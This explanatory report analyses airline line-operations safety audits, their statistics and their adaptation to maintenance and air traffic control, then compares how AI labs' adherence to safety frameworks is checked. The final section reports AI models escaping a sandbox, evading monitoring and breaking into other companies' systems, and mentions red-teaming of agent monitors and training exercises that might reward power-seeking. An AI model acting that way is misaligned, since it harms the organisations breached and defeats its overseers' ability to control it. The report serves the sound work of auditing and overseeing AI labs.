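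An airline can also do little about "those crews", because observers do not record names. It can only train everyone or a whole group. One of the FAA's sample goals is a lesson on deliberate noncompliance for pilots about to become captains.

Many results fall between the two figures, and the rule does not cover them. In the 2013 archive, for example, observers recorded checklist errors on 26 percent of flights.

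Frequent departures from a procedure don't prove that it is bad. A rule that guards against a rare event seems useless on almost every flight, and crews who skip it usually see no harm. The FAA calls shortcuts based on mistaken ideas about safety "false expertise." Many crews may also get a procedure wrong because they were poorly trained, which is how Darby's account of the IranAir audit explains many errors. If poor training is the cause, the airline should change the training rather than the procedure.

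The rate at which crews depart from procedure is still useful for deciding where to look. To decide what to change, an airline also has to ask what the procedure protects against and why crews skip it.

### From measurement to remeasurement

ICAO and the FAA recommend the same eight steps, which they call the safety change process:

1. Measure normal flights and choose targets for improvement.
2. Analyse each target in detail.
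3. List possible changes.
4. Assess the risks and rank the changes.
5. Choose changes and fund them.
6. Put them into practice.
7. Give them time to settle.
8. Measure again.

ICAO wants the audit report to describe problems and leave solutions to the departments that know the work. Observers may see crews rushing a long checklist, but deciding which items to remove requires someone who knows why each one is there.

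To rank problems, an airline needs to know how often each one occurs and how often crews mismanage it. Merritt and Klinect report that in the 2002–2006 archive, crews mismanaged 13 percent of threats from aircraft faults and 12 percent of threats from air traffic control. Threats from air traffic control were about twice as common. Out of every 100 threats of all kinds, crews mismanaged about three from air traffic control and fewer than two from aircraft faults, so an airline with typical results should start with air traffic control.

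Crews make mistakes while they learn a new procedure, so it is important to let changes settle. Gunther (2003) reports in *LOSA Data and Emergency and Abnormal Situations* that Continental's managers treated change itself as a safety threat. The airline audited its flights and wrote a training course in the first year, trained all its crews in the second and third, and prepared the next audit in the fourth.

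The FAA warns that better results in the second audit may be "cosmetic". Crews might read their checklists more faithfully without catching any more errors, so the airline should measure both checklist use and error detection.

### Crews who land when they should not

The unstable approach is the hardest test of the FAA's rule of thumb. Crews must have the aircraft settled on its path by a set height. In the definition Werfelman reports from Klinect's 2013 talk, that height is 1,000 feet when pilots are flying by instruments in poor visibility and 500 feet in clear weather. From there, the speed must stay between 5 knots below and 10 knots above the target, and the aircraft must descend no faster than 1,000 feet a minute and stay close to the centre of the radio beams that mark its path to the runway. A crew outside these limits should normally go around, which means breaking off the landing,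 climbing away and trying again.

Very few do. In the 2002–2006 archive, 5 percent of flights had an unstable approach, and only 5 percent of those crews went around. In the 2013 archive, 4 percent of flights had one. Out of 10,000 flights, that means 400 unstable approaches, which ended as follows:

| Outcome | Share of unstable approaches | Flights out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uneventful landing | 87% | 348 |
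| Landing long, short or well off the centreline | 10% | 40 |
| Go-around | 3% | 12 |

The accident record suggests that the rule against landing from an unstable approach is a good one, although 97 percent of crews in that position break it. By the FAA's rule of thumb, a rule broken that often is probably a bad one. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, cites a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft ran off the end or side of the runway. Just under half of the landing excursions followed an unstable approach, but only about 4 percent of approaches are unstable. If that 4 percent held throughout the period, an unstable approach was roughly 20 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. (Taking the unstable share of excursions as 48 percent, the calculation is 48/4 = 12 against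 52/96 = 0.54.) Some of this difference may come from bad weather, which can both upset an approach and make the runway slippery.

Pilots have little chance to notice this risk, because crews that land from an unstable approach almost always do so without an accident. Even if every airline accident in 2025 had followed an unstable approach, the rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights would mean only one accident in about 30,000 unstable approaches.

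Blajev and Curtis also claim that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents, which is probably too high. They seem to have multiplied the 65 percent of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83 percent of runway excursions that a go-around would have avoided. But some approach and landing accidents are not runway excursions, and the 83 percent may not apply to them.

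### Enforcing the rule or redrawing the limits

Blajev and Curtis found that managers were largely disengaged from the problem and that the industry had come to accept it. They recommended that airlines set targets for how often crews comply and follow up without punishment on every unstable approach that ends in a landing. They also thought automatic cockpit alerts might be the most effective measure.

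There is some evidence that attention from managers helps. Klinect found several airlines with unstable approaches on fewer than 1 percent of flights. These airlines typically talked to pilots who had flown unstable approaches and wanted the aircraft stable by 1,500 feet, which gave crews more time to correct their speed. They may also have had easier routes or better-trained pilots. But a higher limit can lead crews to break other rules. The Boeing 777 captain who ignored a controller's speed instruction did so to be stable by 1,500 feet.

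The main argument against strict enforcement is that go-arounds are also risky. They are rare, so crews get little practice, and they raise the risk of losing control of the aircraft. Pilots surveyed for the project reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft performance limit. At that rate, if all 400 crews in the table had gone around, 40 would have had a potentially hazardous outcome, the same as the number of poor landings.

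The two figures are not directly comparable, because observers recorded the landings while pilots recalled the go-arounds. Neither figure measures how severe the events were. Crews who went around more often would probably get better at it. But the calculation shows why Blajev and Curtis want crews to go around only when landing is the riskier choice.

The existing limits do not always identify those cases. Pilots in the survey considered the limits unrealistic, and Blajev and Curtis concluded that the Foundation's own guidance might encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. They proposed separating the definition of a stable approach from the decision to go around. For example, a crew flying 12 knots too fast at 1,000 feet but slowing down might continue if its speed was within limits by some lower height. The project's review committee wanted an operational trial before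 the Foundation formally adopted new limits.

Later in 2017 the Foundation asked ICAO to make airlines track how often crews go around when they should, and set targets (Curtis, 2017). It also asked ICAO to loosen its list of what makes an approach stable by changing "shall" to "should".

These requests fit together because it is easier to enforce a limit that pilots consider sensible. But looser limits make an airline's figures improve even if its crews fly as before. An airline can guard against this by applying both the old and the new limits to its flight-recorder data.

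Airlines can also make unstable approaches less common. Klinect found no clear link to a threat in 70 percent of them and attributed these to poor hand-flying, which calls for training. The other 30 percent involved threats such as weather or difficult instructions from controllers. Gunther (2006) reports in *"Threat & Error Management" for Flight Test* that airlines and controllers together designed a new approach procedure for Orlando, one of several airports where arriving aircraft tended to be left too high or too fast.

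Continental's 1996 audit found that the airline had no clear guidelines on when to go around, so it could not reasonably blame its crews for failing to follow them.

### What airlines changed and what followed

After that audit, Continental set up committees from several departments to work on the findings and gave all its pilots a one-day course in managing threats and errors. It audited its crews again in 2000, on 385 flights. Merritt and Klinect quote Gunther as saying that approaches outside the limits had fallen by 70 percent and that crews were using checklists much better.

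Gunther's slides from earlier the same year give different figures, a 70 percent fall in checklist errors and a 60 percent fall in unstable approaches. He may have mixed up the two numbers on one occasion. Either way, the fall in unstable approaches was large, and according to the slides, flight-recorder data confirmed it.

The checklist result is weaker. Gunther's 2003 presentation reported that "protocol" checklist errors had dropped significantly, while unintentional ones had not changed. It did not define protocol errors, but they were presumably deliberate, such as running a checklist from memory. If checklist errors fell by 70 percent and unintentional ones did not fall, nearly all of the improvement came from crews choosing to follow the procedure, which is the kind of change they can most easily make just while an observer is watching.

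After Continental shortened the normal checklists for the Boeing 737, its 737 pilots were less satisfied with their checklists than they had been in 1996.

At the unnamed airline in ICAO's manual, unstable approaches fell by 62 percent between 1996 and 1998, checklist errors fell from 25 to 15 percent, and the share of errors that crews caught and dealt with rose from 15 to 55 percent. Observers used stricter limits for approaches in 1998, so the 62 percent figure may understate the improvement. The airline may well be Continental, given the dates and the similar results, so ICAO's example and Continental's should not count as two independent successes.

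ICAO's data came from only 100 flights. Even if observers had watched 100 flights in each year, the fall in checklist errors would be too small to rule out chance.

Cord and Powell treated deliberate departures from procedure at Air Mobility Command as signs of flawed processes. This led to simpler checklists, improved aircraft systems and revised procedures. They report no figures from after the changes, so it is unclear whether crews now follow the simpler checklists more closely.

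### What before-and-after comparisons cannot show

None of these comparisons had a control group, so they can't separate the effect of the audit from that of other changes over the same period. In a financial filing, Continental described a plan, already under way in 1995 and 1996, to change the company fundamentally, including its employees' morale and working conditions. In February 1996 a Continental DC-9 landed in Houston with its wheels up, as described in the NTSB's *Wheels-Up Landing, Continental Airlines Flight 1943* (1997). Happier pilots might have flown more carefully in 2000 without any audit, and the accident had already given managers a reason to tighten up approaches.

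The observers can also change. In 2000, observers who were Continental pilots recorded more errors than the University of Texas observers did. If the mix of observers was different in 1996, that difference explains part of any change in the error count.

If an airline measures 20 kinds of error and targets the worst three, some of those three probably rank among the worst partly because of bad luck in the sample. They will tend to look better in the next audit even if the airline does nothing, an effect called regression to the mean.

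An airline could better estimate the effect of a change by introducing it in some fleets first. If unstable approaches fell from 16 to 10 percent in those fleets and from 16 to 13 percent in the others, the airline could attribute about 3 of the 6 percentage points to the change. Choosing the first fleets at random would make the comparison stronger.

### The fall from 16 to 12 percent

The FAA illustrates the eight steps with an airline that finds unstable approaches on 16 percent of its flights and aims to halve that to 8 percent. A committee defines the limits, reviews procedures and training, and makes changes. Three years later, a second audit finds 12 percent, and the airline concludes that the changes worked. The FAA doesn't question this conclusion and mentions only that the airline observed more than 50 flights in each fleet.

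Suppose the airline observed 300 flights in each audit. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference between two percentages, is:

standard error = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n) = √((0.16 × 0.84 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 300) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

The 4-point fall is therefore only 1.4 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for ruling out chance. Even if nothing had changed, two such audits would differ by at least 4 points about one time in six.

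The next table shows how large the audits would have to be for an 80 percent chance of detecting different falls:

| Fall in unstable approaches | Standard errors, with 300 flights per audit | Flights needed in each audit |
|---|---|---|
| 16% to 12% | 1.4 | about 1,200 |
| 16% to 8% | 3.0 | about 250 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 1.6 | about 900 |

An audit of 300 flights could therefore have shown whether the airline had met its target, but not whether it had got halfway there. An airline with the archive's average of 5 percent would need about 900 flights per audit even to detect a halving of that rate. Both audits would need more flights if some observers were stricter than others.

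Observing 1,200 flights would take 80 to 120 observers at the FAA's recommended 10 to 15 flights each, which few airlines could spare. Flight recorders can cheaply supply data on that many approaches. Airlines have to rely on observers to catch missed callouts and skipped checklist items, so they can detect only large changes in how often these happen.

### Why findings go unused

Many airlines never take a second measurement. Klinect said in 2013 that airlines often hand the results to people in flight operations, standards or training who already have too much to do and are "always fighting the latest crisis". "There's no crisis or urgency associated with predictive data," he said. A finding that crews skip an altitude callout is easy to postpone because nothing has happened yet.

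Departments may also resent the findings. ICAO describes a large airline whose safety department ran its own line audit, which was not a LOSA. The data were sound, but the flight operations and training departments were not very receptive because they felt threatened by another department telling them what was wrong. A few years later the airline held a successful LOSA with those departments and the pilots' union on the steering committee from the start.

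Before an audit with the LOSA Collaborative, an airline and its pilots' association sign an agreement that obliges both to use the results to improve safety. Klinect recommended an independent review board, made up mainly of line pilots, to study the data and propose solutions to management. Its members would have the time that busy departments lack, but managers would still have to approve the changes and pay for them.

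## Adapting the audit to other kinds of work

A flight suits this kind of audit well because it has a definite start and end, a manual prescribes most of what the crew does, and a colleague can watch from a spare seat. Aircraft mechanics and air traffic controllers work under different conditions, but both groups have tried versions of LOSA.

The air traffic version of the audit is the Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS). ICAO formed a study group for it in 2004, and the first tests took place in Australia and New Zealand in 2005, according to *State of the art on field data collection about air traffic control* (2007), a review for the French civil aviation authority (DGAC). Henry's *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS)* lists further trials in Canada and Finland and a first full survey in Australia in 2006. Henry worked in the Texas group and later directed the NOSS Collaborative,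 which runs these surveys.

Continental, Delta and other airlines had their own audit programmes for maintenance. A task force of Airlines for America, the trade association for US airlines, drew on these to develop common forms with the FAA. One set covers maintenance and the other the ramp, where staff load, fuel and service parked aircraft. More than 100 technicians and ramp workers tried them out, according to the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)*.

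Researchers at Cranfield University ran a separate trial at the maintenance company of a large British airline. Observers found errors in 86 percent of observations (Werfelman, *Mining Maintenance Data*, 2013). *Finavia NOSS Trial Report* (Patterson, 2007) gives the most detailed figures for air traffic control, from a trial at Finland's air navigation provider. The table shows both trials alongside the 2002–2006 cockpit archive.

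| | Cockpit archive | British maintenance trial | Finnish air traffic trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What observers watched | One flight | One routine check of an aircraft | One controller's position |
| Average length | – | 2.5 hours | 52 minutes |
| Observers | Mostly pilots | Seven maintainers | Six controllers |
| Observations | 4,532 | 56 | 63 |
| Threats per observation | 4.2 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Errors per observation | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
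| Observations with an error | about 80% | 86% | 87% |
| Errors mismanaged | 25% | 30% | 5% |

### What replaces the flight

The Cranfield researchers chose the line check, a set of routine inspections and small repairs that mechanics do between flights. It has three stages: preparing in the office, working on the aircraft and completing the paperwork. The observer followed one person, usually the mechanic who would sign off the check.

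Some maintenance is harder to divide up for observation. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the example of a heavy check of a large jet, which lasts far longer than one shift, so an observer would have to choose a single task within it.

Air traffic controllers have no natural equivalent of a flight, because aircraft are present both when they take over a position, such as the desk for one block of airspace, and when they hand it on. Henry's group found that watching a position for about an hour gave good data. They described the unit of observation as the position rather than the person to stress that they were assessing the system.

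Longer observations are more likely to include an error. *Ensuring Safe Performance in ATC Operations* (2011), a white paper by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL and the American regulator, the FAA, reports that observers at two American control centres recorded 2 errors per hour. If errors occurred at random at that rate, 63 percent of half-hour observations would contain at least one, compared with 86 percent of one-hour observations and 98 percent of two-hour ones. The Finnish observations lasted from 25 to 75 minutes, so their 87 percent partly reflects their length. Errors per hour are easier to compare. The rate was about 3.2 in the Finnish trial, 2 in the American ones and 1 in British maintenance.

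An hour-long observation can also miss the consequences of an error. About 17 percent of the Finnish errors involved handing over, opening or closing a position, and nearly half of these were incomplete briefings. An incomplete briefing affects the next controller, perhaps after the observer has left. If someone observes that controller, the briefing counts as a threat, because NOSS counts only the observed person's mistakes as errors.

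### Having a written rule to compare with

Mechanics in the British trial did not use their written checklists in half of the observations. They generally used them for weekly and larger checks but not for daily and pre-flight checks. They told the researchers that the company archived only the checklists for the larger checks. The others were too long, included tasks that nobody could finish in the time allowed, and did not follow the order in which mechanics worked. By the FAA's rule of thumb, an error this common suggests a problem with the procedure, and the company set up a group to review the checklists.

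Written procedures cover less of controllers' work than of pilots' work. The Finnish trial counted an action as an error if it broke a procedure or "accepted good practice", and Patterson acknowledged that this made the data more subjective. At the Finnish area control centre, which handles aircraft between airports, the most common error was conversation that distracted the controller from the main task (25 of 150 errors).

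A LOSA roundtable can look up whether the manual requires a callout, but it would have to judge when conversation becomes a distraction. Patterson notes that conversation may cause no trouble when the workload is light.

### Observers who understand the work

All these versions use colleagues as observers, because an outsider would struggle to recognise a missing step. This can make it hard to tell whether differences in the findings come from the work or from the observers.

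The Finnish area control centre accounted for 65 percent of the observations but 85 percent of the errors. It averaged 3.7 errors per observation, compared with 1.2 in the control tower and approach unit combined. Patterson noted that the difference was larger than chance would predict. But four area controllers made all the observations at the area centre, while two tower and approach controllers made nearly all the others. The area controllers may have made more errors, or their observers may have recorded more of them. The tower had more undesired states per observation than the area centre, which suggests that its low error count does not mean its work was easier or safer.

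Swapping the observers would help to separate these explanations, but an area controller may not know the tower's work well enough to judge it.

The Cranfield researchers measured how consistent their observers were, a figure missing from the cockpit manuals. After two days of training, the seven observers coded the same written account. Their consistency score (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.6, the lowest the researchers considered acceptable, and coding a written account is easier than observing real work. The researchers recommended a third day of training and another test after each observer's first real observation.

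Mechanics are also less used to being watched than pilots. An observer has to follow a mechanic around the aircraft and sometimes wait with him while passengers board. During these waits, mechanics tended to start a conversation and might even ask for advice or help, which would involve the observer in the work.

### Keeping the guarantee

On paper, all these versions keep LOSA's ten characteristics, including voluntary participation and joint sponsorship by managers and a workforce body. The one exception is that the Cranfield team left out the targets for improvement during its first 12 test observations.

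Anonymity was difficult to achieve in maintenance. The mechanics worried most about what would happen to the information, which the researchers took as a sign of a blame culture. The researchers removed the date from the form and stored the completed forms themselves. But the form still recorded the station, the type of licence and the mechanic's years of experience. One of the four stations had only five maintainers, so anyone there who read a form could probably have identified the mechanic. The mechanics' anonymity therefore depended heavily on the researchers keeping the forms from managers.

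Only two mechanics refused to be observed in the main trial. Afterwards, all 56 participants said the observer had not changed their behaviour. This is weak evidence, since people may not notice that they are being more careful or may not want to say so. But mechanics who were trying to impress the observer would probably not have left their checklists unused in half of the observations.

Controllers have stronger rights than pilots. They can stop an observation at any time and ask for the records to be destroyed, according to the EUROCONTROL/FAA paper. SKYbrary's *NOSS Operating Characteristics* reports that refusals were rare in the 2005 to 2007 trials, and that a few controllers declined only because observers had already watched them once or twice.

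NOSS adds a "stop rule", which does not appear among LOSA's characteristics. If something happens that controllers must report by law or under the provider's rules, the observer stops and the survey leaves out the whole observation. The event then goes through the provider's normal reporting system, so the survey's protections presumably no longer cover it.

Discarding observations that include a reportable incident removes the ones in which most went wrong. Henry reports that the field trials repeatedly found such incidents in 6 to 10 percent of observations. A survey of 100 planned observations would therefore lose six to ten of them, and its report would make the operation look safer than it was.

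The Finnish trial had no reportable events in 63 observations. If the true rate had been 6 percent, the chance of seeing none would have been about 2 percent. Finland may have had safer traffic, or its rules may require controllers to report fewer kinds of event. SKYbrary notes that stop rules differ between providers, so surveys in two countries may leave out different things.

In a maintenance audit, if a mechanic skips an inspection and the observer says nothing, the aircraft may take off with a fault. The Cranfield observers therefore agreed to stop the work if they saw a risk of injury or damage. If a mechanic left out a task that might affect whether the aircraft was fit to fly, they would wait until the observation was over to tell him, which kept the record intact and still let him correct the omission before the next flight.

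### Consequences that observers do not see

Mechanics did not notice, or did not act on, 93 percent of their errors, compared with about 45 percent for pilots in the cockpit archive. Of the mechanics' errors, 70 percent had no recorded consequences. So at least 63 percent of their errors ended harmlessly without the mechanic doing anything, even if every error that had consequences was one the mechanic did not act on. The same calculation for pilots gives about 20 percent.

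This does not show that maintenance errors are safer. A pilot who selects the wrong altitude usually sees the result within minutes, while a loose panel may not cause trouble until the aircraft is in the air. On a sample form from the British trial, a mechanic did not inspect the area around a cargo door because a baggage belt was in the way, and he did not go back after the belt was moved. The observer coded the error as inconsequential, assuming that somebody would check the area before departure the next day, but the next shift may also work without a checklist.

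The Finnish figure of 5 percent mismanaged errors is hard to interpret for other reasons. About half of the errors (91) were in communication, and only 3 of those were mismanaged, a low rate similar to the one for communication errors in the cockpit. Errors in instructions to aircraft were mismanaged more often, but there were only six of them.

NOSS's definition of an undesired state, unlike LOSA's, includes states that the person being observed did not cause. Observers in Finland recorded 26 undesired states, only four of which resulted from controllers' errors. Some of the others came directly from threats, such as blocked taxiways. Counts of undesired states in the cockpit and the control room therefore measure different things.

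### Asking people to explain what they did

In *State of the Art LOSA*, a review for the French civil aviation authority, Joseph and Moulin (2005) doubted that observers could reliably code errors by watching alone. Their study, LOSANGE, was meant to help French airlines decide whether to adopt the method. They pointed out that the threat and error model came from analysing accidents and incidents, where investigators can reconstruct which event led to which. An observer has to work out these links while the events are happening.

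A pilot who uses the wrong phrase on the radio may have misspoken, never learned the phrase or deliberately taken a shortcut. Pilots may also sometimes leave an error alone on purpose, because it poses no risk and correcting it would take attention from something else. LOSA codes this as a failure to respond.

In the Finnish data, nobody appeared to notice 109 of the 174 errors, but Patterson wrote that controllers may have noticed some of them and decided they did not matter.

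Joseph and Moulin recommended a structured debriefing after each observation. The Day 2 Day survey, a British and Irish alternative to NOSS, includes one. Observers watch for one or two kinds of good practice, such as scanning the radar screen regularly, rate how often the controller uses them and then discuss the session with the controller. The survey does not produce an error rate, so its results cannot replace LOSA's figures. LOSA observers avoid asking pilots to explain their errors so that they don't seem like examiners.

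The debriefing may still be worth that risk where the reasons for errors matter most. At one British unit, managers thought a pattern of errors came from how controllers handled flight strips, the slips that record each flight's details. After reviewing the observations with controllers from the sectors concerned, they concluded the problem was how controllers scanned the radar and the strips.

Observers using the FAA-sponsored maintenance forms mark items on a checklist instead of writing a narrative, which is cheaper and requires less training. But a ticked box would not show that a mechanic skipped an inspection because a baggage belt was in the way.

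### Whether there are enough observations

Routine checks and control-room shifts happen every day, so in principle there is plenty to observe, but cost is a bigger obstacle. Joseph and Moulin put the cost of a cockpit audit at roughly €350,000, and an airline needs two to see whether anything has improved. A small maintenance company or control tower would probably struggle to justify that expense.

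Patterson considered the Finnish trial about a third the size of a proper survey, which would need at least 40 observations in each of the three units. The tower had 13 and the approach unit 9. Each observer also made about ten observations. If results from the same observer were only slightly alike (ρ = 0.1 in the formula for effective sample size), the 63 observations would count as about 32 independent ones. The 27 percent of observations with an undesired state would then have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

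The 2011 white paper described only the 2006 trial in Finland, which suggests that no full survey had followed by then. NOSS did spread elsewhere. Flight Safety Australia's *Communication threats and errors for air traffic control* counts about 4,500 observations in countries including Australia, Canada, Ireland and South Korea, and ICAO slides give more than 6,000. But most providers, like most airlines, do not publish their results.

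Evidence from maintenance is more limited. The British trial covered one company and had no second round, so nobody knows whether mechanics used the new checklists more. Air France also adopted a maintenance version, which was the subject of a 2016 article in the FAA's *Aviation MX Human Factors Quarterly*. The FAA's account of the forms it sponsored explains how the task force developed them but gives no error rates from their use.

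In air traffic control, reportable incidents are common enough to compare with observations, whereas airline accidents are far too rare. Henry describes a group of sectors with unusually many incidents in which the altitude on the flight strip differed from the one the controller had cleared. Observers there also recorded unusually many errors and undesired states of that kind. In Britain, the results of more than 1,000 Day 2 Day observations matched units' incident records "almost exactly", according to the EUROCONTROL/FAA paper. The paper gives no figures for the match, and the organisations behind it were promoting such surveys. A convincing test would have observers rank the units before seeing the incident records.

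## How adherence to safety procedures is checked at AI labs today

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, also have written safety procedures, but outsiders know much less about how closely lab staff follow them than airlines know about their pilots. Researchers have rated the published rules, and some researchers and lawmakers want auditors to check whether companies comply with them. The labs disclose some of their own failures, and since March 2026 outside evaluators have worked inside two of them.

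### What a safety framework asks staff to do

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it applies. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many companies promised to publish one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve that had and six that had not.

A framework typically sets thresholds. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company should have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. For staff, this means four kinds of work:

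- running evaluations at set points, such as testing whether a new model could help with a cyberattack before the company releases it;
- applying safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security against theft;
- recording who decided that the model was safe enough, and on what evidence;
- escalating alerts, for example when monitoring software flags an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) for trying to get around a restriction.

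Staff can skip these steps or do them late or carelessly, just as pilots can with a checklist. But a lab's public framework is closer to an airline's general safety policy than to its cockpit manual. Any more detailed instructions are mostly internal, so outsiders often cannot tell exactly what an employee should have done.

### Ratings of the published text

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four areas, each worth a quarter of the total score. For each criterion, the researchers compared the framework's text with a checklist and gave a score from 0 percent (not mentioned) to 100 percent (the highest standard). One researcher scored three areas and another scored the fourth, and two more then reviewed all 780 scores.

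| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Median of the twelve | Cohere (lowest) | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 18% | 8% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 16% | 7% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 17% | 5% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 21% | 12% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 20% | 7% | 75% |

A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score only 54 percent, as the last column shows. This is partly because the benchmark is demanding. The researchers call it aspirational, since other industries have had decades to develop such practices.

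The ranking depends on what evidence the raters consider. The researchers gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent because it also considered evidence beyond the frameworks. SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Some of the frameworks have changed since the ranking, including Anthropic's, which the company replaced in February 2026.

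The most useful finding for measuring adherence is that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. The researchers scored this language lower than firm commitments, and it also makes departures hard to identify. If a policy says that outsiders will test a model "as appropriate" and none do, the company may have broken the policy or judged that a test wasn't appropriate. A lab with vague rules can therefore record fewer departures, as an airline with few rules can.

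A company can also reduce its violations on paper by loosening the rule, as an airline would by loosening its limits for a stable approach. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

The scores do not measure whether staff follow the frameworks. A careful company that publishes little will score lower than one that promises a lot and ignores its promises. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where companies usually publish them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell which companies work carefully and which ignore their promises. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal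 audits because they do not promise even that the company will audit itself.

### Proposals for reviews and audits

Homewood and colleagues proposed in May 2025 that outside parties review whether companies comply with their own frameworks. Of the proposals, this comes closest to measuring adherence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites their observations that employees may withhold or alter information in interviews because of psychological, organisational or legal pressures, but may also mention, in informal conversations, concerns they have not raised with management. LOSA observers partly avoid the problem of withheld or altered information by watching crews instead of relying on their accounts.

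Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) made a broader proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Independent auditors would verify companies' safety claims and compare the companies' practices with their stated policies, with regulations and with the best practice in the industry. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material such as governance records.

The proposal has four "assurance levels", which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. Auditors at the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They do not think anybody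 can yet audit at the top two levels.

They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They would therefore review matters that change slowly, such as governance, periodically, review major changes when they happen, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Airlines can wait three years between audits because a cockpit manual changes slowly, but an AI lab probably cannot.

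The audit reports they describe would cover the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and reasoning, and recommendations. An auditor could include a count of missed steps under these headings but would not have to, and could conclude that a company broadly follows its policy without stating how often it doesn't. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they stand to gain if audits become standard. This is a reason to value their proposal for a separate body to check the auditors, though it does not make their argument wrong.

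### What the law requires

In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance", according to Charnock and colleagues. The audit covers the duties in the same section of the law. How much it reveals about everyday work will depend on how closely auditors look at internal records and whether they publish more than a verdict.

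California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent evaluators to test models, which checks the product rather than the staff.

Fines make a company more likely to take its framework seriously, but they also give it reasons to write vague rules and to avoid counting its own departures, since a count could become evidence against it. Pilots don't face this trade-off in a LOSA because of the non-jeopardy guarantee. SB 53 fines companies, not individual employees, but managers might still discourage staff from recording a missed step.

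### Failures that labs have reported themselves

Labs publish some of their failures, usually after something has gone visibly wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment), evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems because staff had misconfigured the cybersecurity test environments. Charnock and colleagues report that some of Anthropic's incidents initially went undetected.

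One of Anthropic's disclosures comes closer to showing whether a routine check works. Labs train models on large numbers of exercises that reward success, and a badly designed exercise can reward bad behaviour. Anthropic reviews these exercises before training, with special attention to any that might encourage a model to seek power. It acknowledged that the review had missed some problematic exercises and that it had not quantified how effective the review was.

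These reports have the same weakness as pilots' incident reports, because they contain only what a lab noticed and chose to publish. Some of Anthropic's incidents went undetected for a while, which suggests that labs miss others. The public notices some lapses on its own, such as a missing model card, but it cannot see a skipped internal review.

Most of the reports also describe what a model did, not what the staff did. A misconfigured test environment may mean that an engineer skipped a required check, did it badly, or had no required check to do. Only the first two are departures from procedure. In the third case, better adherence would not have helped, and the company needs to write a rule.

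### The first assessments inside the labs

Outside evaluators used to test models mainly through remote connections, much as customers do. In an embedded assessment, they get employee-like access to the lab's systems, staff and documents, so they can check whether internal safeguards work in practice.

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. One METR staff member spent three weeks at the company red-teaming these systems, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The assessment was a one-off, with only tentative plans for a follow-up.

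The second followed the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, went to OpenAI in July and August to investigate why its agents had behaved as they did. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but agreed to two more visits after the evaluators found gaps in the information it had given them, bringing the total to six days. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, and these agents were often unreliable.

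In airline terms, METR's work at Anthropic resembled a test of the warning systems, and the work at OpenAI resembled an accident investigation. Both were useful, but neither sampled ordinary work. Three weeks of deliberate attacks can show that an alert would fail to go off, but not how often staff ignore alerts.

### The commitments of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis. He argued that they were key to verifying that labs follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access too. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

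Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each evaluator has done or agreed to do.

| Lab | Evaluator | Time | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
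| Anthropic, March 2026 | METR, one person | 3 weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal AI agents |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | 6 days | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident |
| Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR, six people | Ongoing | Risks, incidents and the company's practices |
| OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Apollo Research, six people | 4 months | Whether models try to subvert human control |
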